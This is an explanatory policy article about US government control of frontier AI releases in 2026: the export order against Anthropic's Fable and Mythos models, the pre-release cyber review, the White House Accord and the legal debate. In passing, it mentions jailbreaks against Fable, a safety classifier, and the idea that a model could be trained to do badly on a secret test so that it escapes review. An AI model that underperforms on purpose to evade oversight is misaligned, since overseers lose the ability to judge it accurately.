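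Anthropic did not sue. Only the administration could restore access quickly, and the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public less than two weeks before the order, so a long legal fight would have been expensive even if Anthropic won. Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for lawyers, sued after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable while building it into the company's products. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no export category covered AI models in the cloud.

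Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge decided whether access to an AI model is an export, so the government can claim again that it is. Kessler told the House that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they do not bring their models in for review. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

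### What the order held back

The order kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days, after three days on sale. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a rival's model. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using Fable. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because the organisations that had it were using it to defend computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allied countries' cyber capabilities.

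If Anthropic's tests are right, the order barely hindered attackers who would have used Amazon's technique, because they could have found the same flaws with a weaker model. It may have prevented somebody from finding a better jailbreak during those 18 days, but Anthropic knew of no universal one when it announced Fable's return. The shutdown gave Anthropic time to train the new classifier, though the company might have done so as quickly with the model online.

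The order also could not restrict Chinese models. In mid-June, around the time Fable was offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model yet. It trailed the best American models by months, but the US government could not take it offline. Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable returned.

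It is unclear how many users switched to other models. According to CyberScoop, the senators noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the US Entity List nearly doubled during the shutdown, but a good new model can have that effect by itself. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Price explains much of that share, and 18 days without one expensive American model can hardly have created it.

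Anthropic could comply with the order within hours because Fable's weights never leave servers under its control. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such cases involve exporting access to a capability, not possession of the technology. Phil Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP in 1991, and Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.2. An order like this therefore falls on developers who keep their weights private, and these developers are also best able to fix a jailbreak after release. Anthropic's new classifier covered every Fable user at once, whereas someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

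Foreign politicians reacted strongly to how easily the government had taken the models offline. At a G7 summit lunch in June with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned that the United States would harm its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. According to MeriTalk, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the episode had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI. Those countries have few alternatives, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier AI. Some national projects meant to provide independence are already built on Chinese models, including the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION, which both use Alibaba's Qwen.

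## US government review of new AI models since June 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two models offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a lighter approach. The order invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them, but gives officials no power to block a release. Later that month OpenAI held a model back from the public at the government's request, and lawyers and commentators have argued ever since about whether the system is really voluntary.

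### What the order set up

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, so they could repair their systems first. Officials then drafted an order asking for 90 days of government access to such models. Trump called off the signing because he did not want to slow innovation, and the version he later signed asked for 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

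*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help officials choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

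Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. If a company hands over a model on 1 March, its partners might get it on 31 March. If they then need three weeks to repair their systems, the public gets it on 21 April. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

The test covers only cyber ability, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But another section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

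In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order provided no new money and did not define a covered model. The researchers thought the government could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if the review was too short. They also warned that a government store of sensitive details about the models could attract attackers.

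### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office then asked the company to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

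On 26 June about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. The company complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the public got the model on 9 July.

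| Model | Launch the company had planned | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | No date announced | 3 September | Unknown |

The 13 days are a fair measure because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day, though a staggered launch might have taken some of that time anyway. The review also seems to have changed the product. Altman said that OpenAI "made many changes through the process", as officials found problems and the company either fixed them or defended the behaviour, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. He had an incentive to speak well of officials who would review his next model, and neither side has published what the tests found.

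Nobody has published the date when OpenAI handed over its Astra model for government review, so the timing of the review can only be guessed roughly from other dates. Altman showed Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington in late July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* reported that it had no release date. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The government had finished its review framework by 3 August. A 30-day review that began that day would have ended on 2 September, the day before the launch, though this may be a coincidence.

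Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as having a critical level of cyber capability, so it was the kind of model the order was written for. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary. "But we of course did it," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

The government does not necessarily cause every delayed launch after June 2026. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own safety concerns. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

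### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

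There is a good argument for keeping the test secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. But Trump ordered secrecy only for the test, not for the procedure, which covers who submits a model, when, and who decides what happens next. China's chatbot regulator publishes its pass marks and a list of the services it has approved. In the United States, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

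In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework to the industry. A large company that has read it can plan launches around it, while a small developer who hasn't must ask the government whether the rules apply and may not know what the answer will involve.

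### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor models in training and in use, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), mentions no power for the auditor or the committee to stop a launch.

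Trump called the standards "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. President Biden had obtained voluntary safety promises from many of the same companies in 2023, but the Accord now has dates, which the White House announced on 3 December.

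| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have the board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines come from a Reuters report that CNA published as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have few agreed standards to audit against.

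The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, because subscribers are already suing four of the six companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who compared an antitrust exemption to digging a moat, is one of the officials leading the new task force on AI policy. The task force should report around the start of February 2027.

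### A licence in all but name?

Three days after OpenAI's limited launch, Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Anthropic had not been a special case. Conner made the fuller argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that officials now set the standards a model must meet, decide who gets it early and influence when the public can have it. In his account, every developer could see from the June export order what might happen if it refused.

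People on the right have made similar complaints. According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute feared that officials could use the review as a weapon. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised the export order, wanted the courts to test the June restrictions. Even before the export order, the legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, published on Mondaq, said that taking part might be close to compulsory, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny.

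Defenders can argue that the reviews have imposed little burden so far. OpenAI called the restriction on GPT-5.6 a short-term step that would lead to wider availability, and the model reached the public after 13 days. The government has published no refusal. The order sets no penalty for companies that don't take part, and companies were already giving government testers early access before June under agreements with the Commerce Department. Altman, who had objected to the limited preview, later described the review as collaborative and praised the testers' technical skill.

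Whether the review system amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses a government request, and there is only one example. On 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5, and the order arrived the same day. Officials had a specific security complaint, so the case does not prove that they would punish a company just for skipping a review. But a company planning a launch worth billions of dollars would be unlikely to take that risk, so the system can work much like licensing without officials having to refuse a licence.

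Conner worries most about favouritism. Because the rules are secret, he writes, the administration could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The president could also hold up one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner reports no evidence that either has happened. The objection to the design is still reasonable, because outsiders would have no way of finding out.

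The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, described earlier, partly explains this fear. The review restrains models because they may be too dangerous, whereas the Pentagon used a security power against a supplier that had put limits on its own model. Soon after Anthropic refused to drop those limits, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work. Anthropic lost its case in September and asked the full appeals court in October to rehear it. If the ruling stands, a company that refuses a government customer on safety grounds can lose that customer's whole market, which gives it another reason to agree to requests from other parts of the government.

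### Could the government block a release by law?

Conner argues that the administration has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. The executive order cannot supply that authority, since it disclaims any licensing power and a president cannot create such a power by order alone. President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models, but a reporting requirement does not let officials stop a release.

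Export law comes closest to giving the government a general power to approve AI models, although no judge has decided whether it covers models used over the internet. Even if it does, a company that checked its customers' passports could keep selling to Americans, but Anthropic had no way to check them in June. A general approval power would also face the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding matters of vast economic and political importance.

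A request is harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, so it had no formal decision to appeal, and it had strong reasons not to sue. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution, and the distributors stopped selling the books. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, but the Court found that the distributors had no real choice and ruled the system unconstitutional. A critic of the AI reviews could argue that developers also had no real choice about requests that followed the export order. The precedent protects only speech, so it would help a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech.

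### Are model weights speech?

The best case for First Amendment protection of AI models starts from the 1999 Bernstein ruling, which treated source code as a way for programmers to express ideas. That reasoning applies better to the code that trains a model than to the weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. No person writes the weights, and nobody reads them to learn what an author thinks.

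Supporters of protection can answer that researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and that publishing weights is a normal way to share a scientific result. Ball gives a different reason in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He wants lawyers to get beyond the slogan that code is speech, and argues that it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model. This argument is about what a model produces, so it would also help users of models like Fable, whose weights never leave the company's servers. Ball asks who outside the laboratories would have the right to sue.

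Weights probably have the weaker claim to be speech, because their main use is to make a machine do something. Even if they are speech, the government could regulate them to some extent. Courts apply a milder test to rules aimed at what code does than to rules aimed at the ideas in it. They also allow some systems of advance approval that have the safeguards the judges in Bernstein's case found missing from the encryption rules. The AI framework would fall short on the same safeguards if a court treated it as compulsory, because its standard is secret, the 30 days cover only the first stage, and the order states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

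A developer that publishes its weights would have the best chance of winning such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and have mostly preferred to negotiate.

### What Congress might change

Several senators have asked the administration to explain the framework, and members of Congress have introduced two bills on the subject. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to manage risk internally, strengthen their corporate governance and undergo independent outside evaluation. That would turn much of the Accord into law and reduce its antitrust risk.

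Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems the June order exposed. He thinks the president may need a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. In return, officials would have to disclose what they had done, the company could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He wants the same protections to apply whichever law the government uses, and to cover open-weight models. Under such a law, the Commerce Secretary could still have taken Fable offline on 12 June, but Anthropic could have asked a judge to review the evidence while the model was down.

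A statute of this kind would settle whether the government has the power, but not whether the First Amendment limits that power. Ball's preferred approach avoids much of that difficulty by regulating the companies rather than approving each model. Requiring a laboratory to have an auditor and secure its computers does not stop it from publishing anything. The FRONTIER Act, as Crowell & Moring describes it, is closer to this approach than to licensing.

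The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including a draft bill that would set out security tests for frontier models. States have moved faster. Illinois now requires safety audits, and in October California's governor signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.
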